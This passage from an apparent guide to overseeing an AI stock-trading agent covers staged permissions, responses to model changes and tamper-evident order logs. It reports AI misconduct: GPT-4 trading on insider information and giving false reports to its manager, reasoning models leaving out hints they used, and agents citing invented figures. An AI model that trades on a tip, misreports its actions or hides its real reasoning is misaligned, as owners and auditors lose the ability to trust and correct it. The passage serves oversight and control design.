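| More than ten exceptions in 120 days | The agent moves back one stage | A corrected forecast that passes on later days |
| The model, prompt or data source changes | The agent moves back to stage 1 or to paper trading | New tests of its estimates, orders and conduct |
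| The owner wants to add options or borrowing | The old permissions stay in force | A new assurance case |
| The records don't match at the end of the day | The agent opens no new positions | A written explanation of the difference |
| A prohibited order reaches the market, or the agent uses inside information | All authority ends, and the owner preserves the logs | A repair, then every stage from the beginning |

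Daily checks for exceptions will trigger the third row by chance more often than the 4% implied by a single check. The only consequence of a false alarm there for the owner is some time at a lower stage, but a single event is enough to trigger the last row.

New permissions require a new case because, as Steptoe points out, a change in an agent's authority or data access can alter its risk even if the model stays the same. In this trading account, borrowing would invalidate the calculation behind the $5,000 bound, and some options could lose more than the whole deposit.

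Model changes are the most frequent problem. The stages before $20,000 take 360 trading days, or about 17 months, and vendors often replace models sooner. Suppose the vendor announces on day 31 of stage 2 that it will retire the model in two months. The evidence about the limits still applies, because the order path doesn't depend on the model, and so does most of the evidence about monitoring, but the evidence about estimates and conduct no longer applies. The owner can start paper trading with the new version at once, but it will complete only about 40 of the 120 trading days it needs before the old version is retired. For the other 80, the account has to hold cash or index funds, or the agent has to trade at stage 1 with $2,000.

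The Steptoe summary of the OCC's framework likewise notes that, for banks, testing a system once may not be enough when its behaviour changes with updates and prompts. A firm with many agents should therefore record which evidence depends on which model version, so it knows which tests to repeat when a vendor changes a model.

### Records that don't depend on the agent's explanation

After a loss, the agent's own account of why it traded is the easiest record to read, but it can be false, or sound sincere and still be incomplete. Most of GPT-4's reports to its manager about its insider trades were false. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints about the answer into test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hints it used only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's mentioned them 39% of the time.

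The reasoning may also cite facts that the agent never looked up, like the invented indicator values described earlier. An auditor who reads only the explanation would see a plausible argument and could not tell that its figures were made up.

The main record therefore has to come from software that the agent can't edit. For each order, it should contain:

- the exact data and instructions the model received, with the time each item arrived
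- the model version, its settings and its complete output
- the result of every check in the order path, and the version of the limits file
- the name of anyone who approved the order, and the screen that person saw
- the broker's replies, the fills and the fees

Saving the output matters because running the model again may not reproduce it, even on the same data. Each entry can include a hash of the previous one to reveal tampering, since changing an old entry breaks every later link. The owner should also store a copy of the latest hash somewhere else, or an intruder could rebuild the whole chain undetected. SEC Rule 17a-4 already requires US brokers to keep electronic records either in a form that nobody can alter or with a full history of changes.

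These records show what the agent knew, what it ordered and why the order path allowed it, but they can't fully explain why the model chose that order. An investigator can test a stated reason by running the model many times with and without the headline it cited. If the model buys the share equally often either way, the headline probably wasn't the reason. The written reasoning is still worth keeping as a lead, since an agent that plans to use a tip may write that down.

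The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* lists records sufficient to reconstruct significant actions as something banks should consider. FINRA has told its members that decisions with many steps can be hard to trace, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*. An owner can test the records before anything goes wrong by choosing 20 past orders at random, hiding the agent's explanations, and asking someone who wasn't involved to work out what the agent saw, which limits applied and who approved each order. If that person can't reconstruct all 20, the agent should open no new positions until the missing information is recorded in the log.
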